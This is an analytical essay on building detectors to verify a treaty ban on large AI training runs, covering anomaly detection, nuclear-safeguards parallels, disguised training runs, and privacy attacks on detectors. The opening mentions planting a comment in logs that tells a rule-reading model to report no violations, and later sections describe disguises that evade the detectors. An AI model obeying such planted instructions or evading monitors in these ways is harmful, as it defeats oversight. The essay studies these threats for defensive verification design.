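However, the inspected side writes the code and logs, and could plant instructions in them, such as a comment telling the model to report no violations. *AdaGuard* guards against this by separating the trusted policy from the untrusted evidence, but that may not be enough. When OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, the model resisted 72.8 percent of users' attempts to trick it into saying a forbidden phrase. Both rivals would also want to be able to examine the model's workings,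 but Shumailov and colleagues point out that attackers can practise on an open model in private until they find something that fools it.

### Learning only what is lawful

The other approach is anomaly detection, also called one-class detection because the training data contain only one class of activity. The simplest version measures how far a new reading is from the average lawful reading.

Suppose a data centre hall answers queries all day. Over many lawful hours, its power swings by 4 percent on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 percentage point. Its outside network traffic averages 100 megabytes a second, with a standard deviation of 20. For an hour with a power swing of $s$ percent and traffic of $t$ megabytes a second, the distance is

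$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{s-4}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t-100}{20}\right)^2}$$

If the two readings vary independently and follow bell curves, only 1 percent of lawful hours will have a distance above 3.03. The states could therefore set the alarm at 3.03. With these invented figures, four different hours would come out as follows:

| Activity | Power swing | Traffic (MB/s) | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
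| Ordinary queries | 5% | 120 | 1.4 | Correctly passed |
| Undisguised training | 12% | 90 | 8.0 | Correctly reported |
| Disguised training | 6% | 130 | 2.5 | Miss |
| Lawful video rendering | 4% | 200 | 5.0 | False alarm |

The detector catches the obvious violation without having been given an example of one. But distance measures how unusual an hour is, which is only loosely related to whether the work done in it is lawful. And with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year at this hall, even if nothing about its work changed.

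### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have long looked for theft without needing examples of it. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, takes the amount of plutonium that entered the plant and subtracts what left and any increase in stock. The remainder, called material unaccounted for, should be zero. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year could lose that much within a measurement error of 0.1 percent, so accurate accounting takes expensive laboratory measurements.

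Scher and Thiergart describe a similar method for AI, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. If inspectors can confirm enough of the entries, they can show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to complete a banned run. Inspectors can add up the hours without examples of violations, but to check an entry they may need a detector, or a sealed room in which to rerun the work.

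Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, wanted to replace some costly measurements with cheaper, less accurate ones. They trained only on normal operation because it can be impossible to supply examples of every believable way to divert material. Related work at Sandia supports that choice. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, trained a detector on one pattern of loss at a simulated uranium enrichment plant. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on that pattern but only 0.02 and 0.00 on two others.

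In the reprocessing detector, neural networks first learn to predict the plant's measurements. A second program then examines the prediction errors by repeatedly splitting the data at random places. Unusual points end up alone after few splits. Because noise makes some lawful points look unusual, the detector raises an alarm only when many unusual points fall close together, for example ten out of fifteen.

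The detector beat traditional accounting at spotting simulated losses under ideal conditions, which included about 100 simulated years of training data and sensors calibrated against one another so that all had the same bias. With sensors calibrated separately, as they usually are today, it did worse than traditional accounting and missed most kinds of loss. Its predictions also did not return to their earlier accuracy after a harmless, temporary disturbance of the sort a leaking vessel might cause. Shoman and colleagues expected it to work poorly even at other plants of the same type.

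A more recent detector handles noise much better. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* (Huang, Evans and colleagues) also used 100 simulated periods of normal operation for training. Its method condenses the readings into a short running summary, filtering out much of the noise. At the highest noise level it scored 0.99 or 1.00 out of 1 on three kinds of material loss, while older methods scored between 0.84 and 0.92. It is still uncertain whether a real plant behaves enough like the simulation. Anomaly detectors can at least learn from real instruments. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (Vasili, 2025) showed this with radiation readings from a research reactor at Purdue University, although it aimed to find faults and abnormal events rather than violations.

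### One class of power readings

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied one-class detection to a single graphics chip. The detector learned only from power readings taken while Llama language models were training. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to that reference class. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, were farther away. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

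The single class here was training, the activity the treaty would ban, so the study illustrates the method but does not remove the need for examples of violations. A detector that needed no such examples would have to learn permitted work and report everything else. That is probably harder, because language-model training runs resemble one another, while permitted work might include chatbots, video rendering and weather forecasts. A violation is also easier to hide when permitted work is more varied.

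### Unusual sites and secret records

A detector trained only on ordinary lawful work will keep flagging sites that are lawful but unusual. *Novel Approaches to Enhancing Anomaly Detection and Surety in Safeguards Data* (2025) notes that nuclear inspectors already have to distinguish routine maintenance and the operation of safety systems from signs of misuse. Sites also differ greatly. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, 2026) describes training a separate model for each surveillance camera and area of interest at nuclear facilities.

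Data centres change faster than most nuclear plants. New chips or a new way of serving queries could make last year's records useless, and the states would have to collect new ones. If a banned run was already under way when they did, the detector would learn to treat it as normal. The states could agree to make lawful work more uniform. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data flowing in and out of each group of chips to what text queries need, which would make it impractical to train one model across many groups. A tight limit would also make unusual traffic easier to notice, but would rule out some legitimate work.

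Records of lawful work can be as secret as records of violations. A year of readings from an inference hall could reveal how many queries it answers and when demand peaks. Branney, Muhammad and colleagues (2021), in *Field Test of a Machine Learning Technique for Safeguards Assessment*, met resistance at an American nuclear fuel plant, where they wanted to use cameras to learn the usual movements of uranium cylinders. The plant did not allow cameras with Wi-Fi, and the team had to overcome the operators' worries about having any cameras at all. Those operators were dealing with their own government's laboratories, and a rival's request for months of continuous recordings would be much harder to accept.

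Records of lawful activity don't incriminate the inspected side, which has plenty of them. Each detector could also stay at its site, so the site's records would never have to leave. But a shortage of data can still make the method fail. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *Limitations for Data-driven Safeguards at Enrichment Facilities*, concluded that scarce data and practical constraints prevented them from building a better machine-learning system for enrichment plants.

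### Violations for the test

Lawful records are enough to set the detector's false-alarm rate, as in the inference hall example, but not to show how often it will miss a violation, because that depends on where violations fall. In the example, only the made-up disguised run exposed the weakness.

The nuclear researchers all needed violations for their tests, and they used simulated or invented ones. Shoman and colleagues simulated four kinds of loss, and Huang and colleagues used 30 simulated examples of each of three kinds. Branney and colleagues describe an earlier trial of their approach, in which the team added invented signs of misuse to invented sensor data. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* (2024) describes a test in which the team deliberately disturbed a simulated reactor and the detector found six significant anomalies that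 were new to it. Rule-reading models also need to be tested on known violations, and Zhang and colleagues had to generate conversations containing them.

These tests are also small. A detector that catches all 30 examples of one kind of loss might still miss about one in ten losses of that kind, and the result is only weak evidence of how well it catches kinds that the testers did not think of.

Training without examples of violations still helps, because the states need one secret collection instead of two. They could use the test examples once inside a sealed facility and release only the error rates. The detector would never learn from those examples, so nobody could extract them from a copy of it. But the test would still need realistic disguises, which states have reason to withhold.

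## Whether substitute examples prepare a detector for real violations

If states withhold their best disguises, the detector has to train on disguises that other people invent. Researchers working on computer chips, network attacks and radioactive materials have trained detectors on staged or simulated examples and then tested them on something different. Some were right almost every time, while others did worse than guessing.

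### Distribution shift

The distribution of a detector's training data is how common each kind of work is in the data and what readings each kind produces. Distribution shift means that the cases a detector is used on have a different distribution from its training data. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, describe three kinds of shift, where $x$ is a reading and $y$ is its correct label.

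Prior shift changes the share of each label, $P(y)$, but each kind of work still produces the same readings. Training jobs made up 62 percent of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection, and 97.4 percent of the alarms were correct. Under a treaty, where violations are rare, most alarms would be false. States can allow for this with arithmetic, without new examples.

Covariate shift changes how common each reading is, $P(x)$, but not how likely a given reading is to indicate a violation, $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a detector trained mostly on large jobs might have to judge mostly small ones. It may do badly on them because it saw few in training, even though what it learned is still correct.

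Concept shift is more serious because it makes some of what the detector learned wrong. The same kind of work now produces different readings, so $P(x \mid y)$ changes. A new chip or a different meter can cause this by accident, and someone who disguises the work causes it deliberately. Lalor and colleagues consider it the hardest kind of shift to correct without labelled examples.

### Staged training runs on nine types of chip

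For the ban on large training runs, the best evidence comes from jobs that Rahman and Tajdari staged without any AI company's secrets. They made 1,404 recordings, of which 1,396 were long enough to use.

Their paper gives three different counts of distinct workloads. Two breakdowns add up to 149 and 152, and a third passage gives 162. Both breakdowns include 93 kinds of training job, 59 of them disguised according to one passage. Repeated recordings of one workload are not independent, so even a detector that caught all 93 kinds might still have a miss rate of about 3 percent.

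The detector's 400 decision trees vote on whether half a minute of readings came from training, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. The test recordings were new, but the detector had apparently learned from other recordings of the same workloads. In harder tests, Rahman and Tajdari left something larger than individual recordings out of the detector's training data.

| Left out of the training data | Accuracy on what was left out |
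|---|---|
| One ordinary workload | 97.6% on average |
| One type of chip (undisguised work) | 99.4% or better |
| One family of disguises | 95.2% on average over 18 families, 59% for the hardest |
| One of two families designed with knowledge of the detector's workings | 43% and 87% |

They developed the disguises over five rounds. In each round they looked for new disguises that got past the current detector, then added examples of them to its training data. A detector trained only on undisguised work missed one family of disguises completely and caught another 6 percent of the time. Once the training data included a family, the detector caught it every time.

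The 95.2 percent average weights every family equally, but a state that wanted to cheat would use whichever disguise worked best, so the lowest figures are more relevant to a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari compare the last row of the table to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator, which they call a disaster scenario. Rival states that share a detector might each have a copy, so they would not need to steal it. They should expect this scenario unless they keep the detector in a sealed room.

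All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings from counters built into the chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress such counters. A treaty would need tamper-resistant counters or outside meters. Rahman and Tajdari tried an outside meter on one desktop computer, and its readings broadly matched the chip's power readings. It also measured extra power that some disguises used elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's counters did not record.

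### From eight chips to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used a single server with eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A banned run might use thousands of chips across many servers.

Undisguised training at that scale is probably easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which leaves additional traces. The detector was right at least 99.6 percent of the time on the four families of disguise that used several chips, even when its training had not included the family being tested.

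Kimpson and colleagues add a physical reason. A chip that trains a model alone never has to wait for others, and its power varies by only a few watts out of about 370. When the chips in a large cluster pause together to exchange results, their power falls by around 30 percent. Because these swings happen at the same time, they add up, so 10,000 chips produce 10,000 times the swing of one. Independent fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of chips, which is 100 times for 10,000 chips.

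Other differences favour the cheat. Rahman and Tajdari disguised their runs with standard software, whereas a state could write its own low-level code. They tested only Nvidia chips, so their results may not carry over to the Huawei chips that a Chinese data centre might use. Large data centres may also lawfully install energy storage to protect the electricity grid from power swings, but this could hide the swings caused by training from a meter at the building's edge. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips.

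Scale also changes what an error rate means. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a detector that read 10,000 chips separately would flag about 306 at any moment in a building with no violations. If the errors were random, the states could ignore a few hundred alarms and investigate several thousand. But chips running the same program are likely to produce the same error. A lawful program unlike the training examples might trigger a false alarm on every chip that runs it, and a disguise that works on one chip might work on all of them.

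Watching for longer has the same limitation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 training runs, hidden by the most effective method they had found, and checked each one every five minutes for a day. They caught 87 percent of the runs, but 25 of the others looked so much like lawful work that the test would never have caught them, however long it ran. In a small experiment, though, training an equally good model with this hiding method took 93 percent more computing.

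These results come from simulated readings. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of the simulation on published measurements. They designed the lawful half themselves, from what is known about how AI companies serve queries, and have not checked it against real readings. The false-alarm rate depends on the lawful half, so it is the less certain result.

### When the examples come from somewhere else

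A detector that does well on its own test data can fail after even a modest change in the experiment. Kimpson recorded 300 examples following Gargiulo and Kulp's published design, and trained a detector that scored 0.93 out of 1 on examples from the same set. On recordings from a separate experiment, made on the same chip with the same probe, the detector caught 0.6 percent of one hidden training run. It also reported training throughout a lawful task, in which the chip was processing users' prompts before answering them.

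Gargiulo and Kulp's two detectors failed in opposite ways on Kimpson's recordings. The one trained on disguised work caught the hidden run but also flagged all the prompt-reading. The one trained only on undisguised work flagged just 2.4 percent of the prompt-reading but missed the hidden run completely. An inspector could not have predicted either result from the detectors' training.

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than any of Gargiulo and Kulp's, so the change was larger than it sounds. A banned run's model would probably be larger than those in the staged examples, and by an even wider margin. Detection also varied over time. When Kimpson used four minutes of query-answering as the standard for normal work, the detector flagged 11 percent of the rest of that session and 29 percent of the same work on other days.

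Detectors trained on staged attacks on computer networks have had similar problems. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes detectors that were trained on one collection of staged attacks and did much worse on another, made a year apart with largely the same attack tools. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which four detectors scored near-perfectly on one collection but at chance level on three others. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which it built with synthetic prompts, also made errors on real conversations, where it flagged harmless discussion of the news.

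Work on radiation gives a clearer idea of which changes between training and testing make a detector less accurate. Khatiwada, Klasky and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra*, trained several programs on simulated gamma-ray readings to estimate what fraction of a piece of uranium was uranium-235. When both training and testing used bare cylinders of uranium, the average error was about 0.002 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. When training used bare spheres and testing used bare cylinders, most of the programs had average errors of 0.10 to 0.15. Errors were about as large when training used bare cylinders and testing used cylinders behind shielding such as lead or iron.

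Training on shielded examples and testing on bare cylinders solved most of the shielding problem. Programs trained on many shielding materials and thicknesses mostly had errors below 0.01 on bare cylinders. The shielded examples were more varied, so the programs had to learn which features of a reading depend on the uranium and which depend on its surroundings.

Khatiwada and colleagues then measured real uranium and plutonium. Their neural network did about as well as the standard analysis software, and better overall than the other programs. But on simulated uranium, a network of this type had made larger errors than the programs based on decision trees. If the researchers had relied on the simulated tests, they would probably have chosen a worse program.

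### How much a few real examples help

In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) measured how many real examples it takes to correct for a flawed simulation. They trained a neural network on about a million simulated readings to recognise 32 radioactive isotopes, then tested it on real readings from a handheld detector. Generating the simulated readings took less than 15 minutes on a laptop.

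They also set a harder task, estimating the proportions of up to 14 isotopes in a mixture. Two different programs simulated all the readings for this task, and those from the second program stood in for real ones.

| Training data | Single isotopes, real test (accuracy) | Mixtures, second simulator (score out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 75% | 0.65 |
| 64 "real" examples only | 80% | 0.23 |
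| Simulated plus 64 "real" | 96% | 0.70 |
| 1,024 "real" examples only | 100% | 0.55 |
| Simulated plus 1,024 "real" | 100% | 0.76 |

For single isotopes, 64 real readings, only about two per isotope, raised accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. With simulated data alone, the network's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, and the real readings cut this gap to about 3. A treaty detector with the larger gap could wrongly report, with high confidence, that a state had committed a violation.

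However, the researchers acknowledge that the real test was easy. Each reading came from a single strong source, and about 500 real readings gave a perfect score without any simulation. On the mixtures, the first 64 examples raised the score by only 0.05. Finding a disguised training run among other work in a busy data centre is probably more like the test on mixtures.

Real readings can help even without labels. In the 2026 study, Lalor and colleagues used unlabelled real readings to adjust a network so that it represented simulated and real readings similarly. Accuracy on single isotopes rose from 75 to 90 percent. On the mixtures, the best result with the unlabelled readings was only 0.70, compared with 0.67 without them.

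This approach is attractive for a treaty because a state could supply readings from its data centre without saying what was running. But the unlabelled readings in the study presumably included all the isotopes the network had to recognise. Readings from a state obeying the ban would contain no banned runs, so the detector could learn from them what lawful work looks like in that data centre, but not how a violation there would differ.

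### When substitutes are good enough

Substitutes work best when the detector relies on something that a cheat cannot change. For instance, nobody can set off a nuclear explosion without producing the fission products that a simulation-trained detector looks for. Training an AI model also leaves a physical trace. Rahman and Tajdari explain that training takes about three times as much computing per token of text as inference, because the chip must also work backwards through the model to calculate corrections. A cheat can disguise training by spreading the extra energy use over time, but cannot avoid it.

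The energy is less conclusive than the fission products because a meter does not measure how many tokens a chip has processed. High power use might just mean many queries. Rahman and Tajdari also looked at how much computing a chip does per byte moved to or from memory. Of 286 ways of running AI models without training them, 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a simple threshold on that measure would not work either.

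The physical limits on disguising a training run may be more useful as a deterrent. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a state that hid a run this way would finish it later or need more chips.

The examples also have to vary in all the ways that real violations might. Rahman and Tajdari's detectors often failed on data-centre chips after training on a single consumer chip. Training on eight types of chip almost eliminated such failures on a ninth, even when the ninth was a laptop chip from a different generation than all the others. But this test probably changed only the chip and not the programs, which came from the same research team. Treaty partners could get more varied disguises by asking several teams to invent them independently.

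States would still need some real cases to set up the detector and check that it works. Kimpson trained a detector only on lawful work and set its alarm threshold using separate recordings of lawful work. It caught all 188 hidden stretches of training in the test. Kimpson then trained it only on query-answering, but kept recordings of an idle chip among those used to set the threshold. These recordings were so unlike the detector's training data that the threshold rose, and the detector missed all 188. It also raised no alarms on lawful work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

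Testing the detector on one known training job would have exposed this fault, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. The test could use a staged run that the treaty exempted from the ban. But Kimpson found that raising the threshold slightly could hide a disguised run while the detector still caught ordinary training. The known job therefore has to be about as hard to recognise as the violation it represents, and only the state that plans to cheat may know how hard that is.

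## What the finished detector reveals

Real examples would fill the gaps that substitutes leave, and a sealed room or multi-party computation can hide the examples during training. But training adjusts the detector's parameters to fit the examples, so the finished detector retains traces of them, and a rival with a copy can study it for years.

### Was this recording in the training data?

Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models usually fit their training examples a little better than new ones. The attacker must already have the record or something close to it, which an intelligence agency might. Suppose State B has secretly recorded the power supply of one of State A's data centres. If B works out that the recording was among the training examples of violations, it learns that A labelled the work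 as a banned run.

These attacks have had limited success on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored below 0.7 on models that had gone through their training data once, as is usual for large models. When one model went through the data ten times, the score rose from 0.573 to 0.797. A detector for meter readings would have few examples and probably go through them many times, so it may be more exposed.

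General models that are further trained on a small private collection also leak more. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.826 for its attack. On one collection, the attack identified 19.8 percent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other records as training records.

Training on more examples makes it somewhat harder to tell whether any one of them was used. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, attacked image classifiers and found that the attacker's advantage over guessing is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class. Halving that advantage therefore takes about four times as many examples, or about 13 times as many for the most exposed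 record. A recording of a state's best disguise would be unlike the other examples, so it would probably be among the most exposed.

### Getting the examples back out

A model that writes text can repeat its training data, which researchers call extraction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. To distinguish memory from good guessing, they compared books in the training data with newer books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of it word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage.

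Many copies and quotations of a famous novel are probably online, whereas a secret recording might appear in the training data only once. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that their attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 of them correctly. Even the easiest of these records to extract would have required about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of success. Being hard to extract is therefore weak evidence that a record is safe from membership inference.

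A detector that answers only yes or no cannot output a recording it trained on, but a rival that has its weights can try to reconstruct the training data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied a well-known attack of this kind in *No Prior, No Leakage*. They proved that many different training sets fit the same weights equally well, and that some of these can be arbitrarily far from the real one. In their experiments, the attack did worse the less the attacker knew about the data beforehand.

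That is little reassurance against a rival with its own data centres. The attacks are also improving. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that, in a test with 100 training examples, reconstructions from the weights alone got better as the network got wider.

The rival may not need an exact recording. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. An attacker who reconstructs cats and dogs that weren't in those photographs still learns what sort of pictures the training data contained. Similarly, reconstructing a typical violation from a treaty detector might show what a state's disguises have in common.

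These attacks, called model inversion, usually search for inputs that the model confidently puts in the chosen class. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that recent attacks use a generative model trained on public data to keep those inputs realistic. A public collection of staged training runs could therefore help a rival. Hiding the weights may not prevent these attacks. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), attacks that use only a model's outputs can produce better reconstructions than attacks that use its internal calculations.

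Outputs can also reveal general facts about the training data that are unrelated to the model's task. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of inferring the ratio of men to women in a race classifier's training data. A rival might similarly estimate what share of a state's recordings came from each type of chip.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of recordings that differ in one record, and let $M(D)$ be the detector that a training procedure with some randomness in it produces from $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible detectors,

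$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, training produces any given detector with almost the same probability whether or not the record was in the training data. The second number, $\delta$, allows for very unlikely exceptions and should be tiny.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $O$ be all the detectors that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain recording was in the training data. If it was, the probability of that conclusion is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore, as Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) explain in *That which we call private*,

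$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

If the attacker accepts a 1 percent false-positive rate and $\delta$ is negligible, the limits are:

| ε | Largest share of training records the attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | no useful limit |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives 2,981 percent. In fact, it stops limiting this attacker at all once $\varepsilon$ passes about 4.6.

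Known attacks usually do much worse than the formula allows. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a model with a guarantee as weak as $\varepsilon = 100$ and identified 8.9 percent of the training records at a 5 percent false-positive rate. They called their attack fairly simplistic, though. A state has to assume that its rival has better methods than the published ones, so a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet is valuable.

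It also holds against an attacker who knows every record except the one in question. Two states training a detector together come close to this, since each knows all the examples it supplied. By contrast, the attacks that Tobaben and colleagues ran assume that the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data, which gives each record some extra protection.

Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples a detector trained without any special method would need to give the same protection as $\varepsilon = 1$. With two classes, protecting a typical record would take about 2,700 examples per class at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Protecting the most exposed record would take about 7 million, even at a 10 percent false-positive rate. By comparison, Rahman and Tajdari's collection had 867 training jobs and 537 others.

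### Training with noise

The usual way to get the guarantee is to add random noise during training, in a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

1. The computer picks a random batch of recordings.
2. For each recording, it calculates how that recording alone would change every number in the detector.
3. It measures the overall size of each recording's change and scales down any that exceeds a fixed limit, $C$. However unusual a recording is, it cannot pull the detector further than this.
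4. It adds up the changes, then adds noise to each number. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
5. It divides by the batch size, updates the detector and starts again with another batch.

The noise multiplier $\sigma$, the number of training steps and the method for picking batches determine $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but a less accurate detector. The third step probably hurts a treaty detector in particular, because the recordings that would change the detector most are often unusual ones, such as a recording of a new disguise.

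Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model trained entirely this way. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google tested about a million samples of the training text and detected none that the model had memorised, though it had found some in every earlier Gemma model.

Private training substantially reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 39.1 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, while an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61.0 percent. On TriviaQA, a quiz, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent and Gemma 3 scored 39.8. Some of this gap is due to Gemma 3's newer design, but Google itself estimated that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

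Treaty partners would have far less data to average the noise over. VaultGemma used a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. If a detector used the same multiplier with batches of 100 recordings, each update would contain about 5,000 times as much noise.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that some of this loss is unavoidable. For one pass through the data in $M$ steps, either the noise multiplier is at least $1/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ or a worst-case attacker has a substantial advantage. With 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.27. Below it, the attacker could tell whether a record was present with false positive and false negative rates both at about 28 percent or less, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably.

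Ertan and van Dijk assume in their proof that the attacker sees every noisy update, as a rival would in ordinary federated learning, and they attribute the limitation to this assumption. If the states train in a sealed room or with multi-party computation, each sees only the finished detector, so they might get the same protection with less noise.

Another way to limit the performance lost to privacy protection is to learn as much as possible from public data. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes using a private collection to choose which public data a model should learn from first. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the final results were about as good as when the choice had no privacy protection. An attack designed to measure the leakage found evidence of an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.131. But the version used for comparison also added noise when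 it trained on the private data, so the result shows only that choosing the public data privately reduces performance little.

Tobaben and colleagues think the total loss of accuracy is often negligible if developers start with a good general model and have tens of thousands of private examples per class. Treaty partners could train their detector on public and staged recordings first, then use the secret ones for a short final stage. But they would probably have only hundreds or thousands of secret recordings, so they should expect to lose some accuracy.

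### Many recordings from one facility

The guarantee weakens when several records share the same secret. If a data centre supplies $s$ recordings, a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for each one becomes, by the formula in *Segmented Private Data Aggregation in the Multi-message Shuffle Model* (2024),

$$(s\varepsilon,\; s\,e^{s\varepsilon}\,\delta)$$

for the data centre as a whole. Suppose each recording has a strong guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. An attacker trying to work out whether the data centre took part faces these limits at a 1 percent false-positive rate:

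| Recordings supplied | ε for the data centre | Limit on the true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 3 | 20% |
| 50 | 5 | no useful limit |

Repeated material has the same effect. Google included some documents up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data and counted each copy separately. For text that appeared seven times, the guarantee of 2 could weaken to 14.

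The states can restore the original protection by adding more noise. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that protecting a contributor with $K$ records takes $K$ times as much noise. The states could also accept only a few recordings from each site, but that would leave fewer examples for training.

A treaty that promised "differential privacy" without saying what it covered would therefore guarantee very little. The text would have to specify $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and whether they apply to a recording, a data centre or everything a state supplies. Companies have had similar trouble with vague promises. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes the method harder to use well, and in 2025 it published guidelines for judging sellers' claims.

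Protecting everything a state supplies would require training to produce nearly the same detector whether or not that state took part, so the detector could learn almost nothing from the state's examples.

### Secret recordings and secret signatures

A detector has to learn the features that violations share. Differential privacy can hide the details of a single recording, such as when a chip failed or how much spare capacity a site had that day, but it is not designed to hide those shared features.

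*Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) draws a similar distinction between membership inference, which tries to learn which records someone used, and attacks that try to learn about the population the records came from. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) points out that differential privacy does not prevent attacks that target the population, because it hides only the contribution of each record.

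This is a serious problem for detecting disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught one family of disguises 6 percent of the time without examples and every time with them. If the states added enough noise to hide, at $\varepsilon = 1$, whether the training data included that family at all, the definition of differential privacy implies that the examples could multiply the detection rate by at most $e$, or about 2.7. The detector would then catch that family at most 16 percent of the time. With the same protection, it would still almost always miss the family that it missed completely without examples.

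A good detector also works as a test of whether a disguise was in the training data. A rival who thinks of the disguise can try it on the detector, and an alarm suggests that someone supplied it. Without the noise, this test would identify the family every time the training data included it, and would give a false positive only 6 percent of the time. The states cannot remove that information without losing the ability to catch the disguise.

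Noise can therefore protect a state whose secrets are in the details of its recordings. In the running case, the basic signature of a large training run is already public, and a state may want to hide only its sites and equipment. Noise does not help when the secret is the disguise itself, or when the detector must tell a warhead from loose uranium.

Some general facts fall between these cases. The mix of chips in a state's recordings describes the whole collection, but the detector may not need it to recognise a violation. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) describes ways to hide such facts, like the overall make-up of a hospital's patients. These methods made an attack less accurate and kept the data much more useful than differential privacy for a whole group would. The states could also remove unnecessary details from the recordings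 before training, as long as nobody needs them to catch a disguise.

### What the verdicts give away

The states could keep the detector secret and release only its verdicts, but well-chosen tests can still reveal a lot about it. Suppose the detector raises an alarm whenever a building's power swings by more than a secret threshold between 0 and 100 percent. If a test at 50 percent raises an alarm and a test at 25 percent does not, the threshold is between 25 and 50 percent. Each test halves the remaining range. After ten tests, the range is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024, of its original width, which is about a tenth of a percentage point.

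A trained detector contains many numbers, and each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Copying a 16-million-bit detector exactly could therefore take at least 16 million questions. But a rival might want only one threshold, or a copy that usually gives the same answers.

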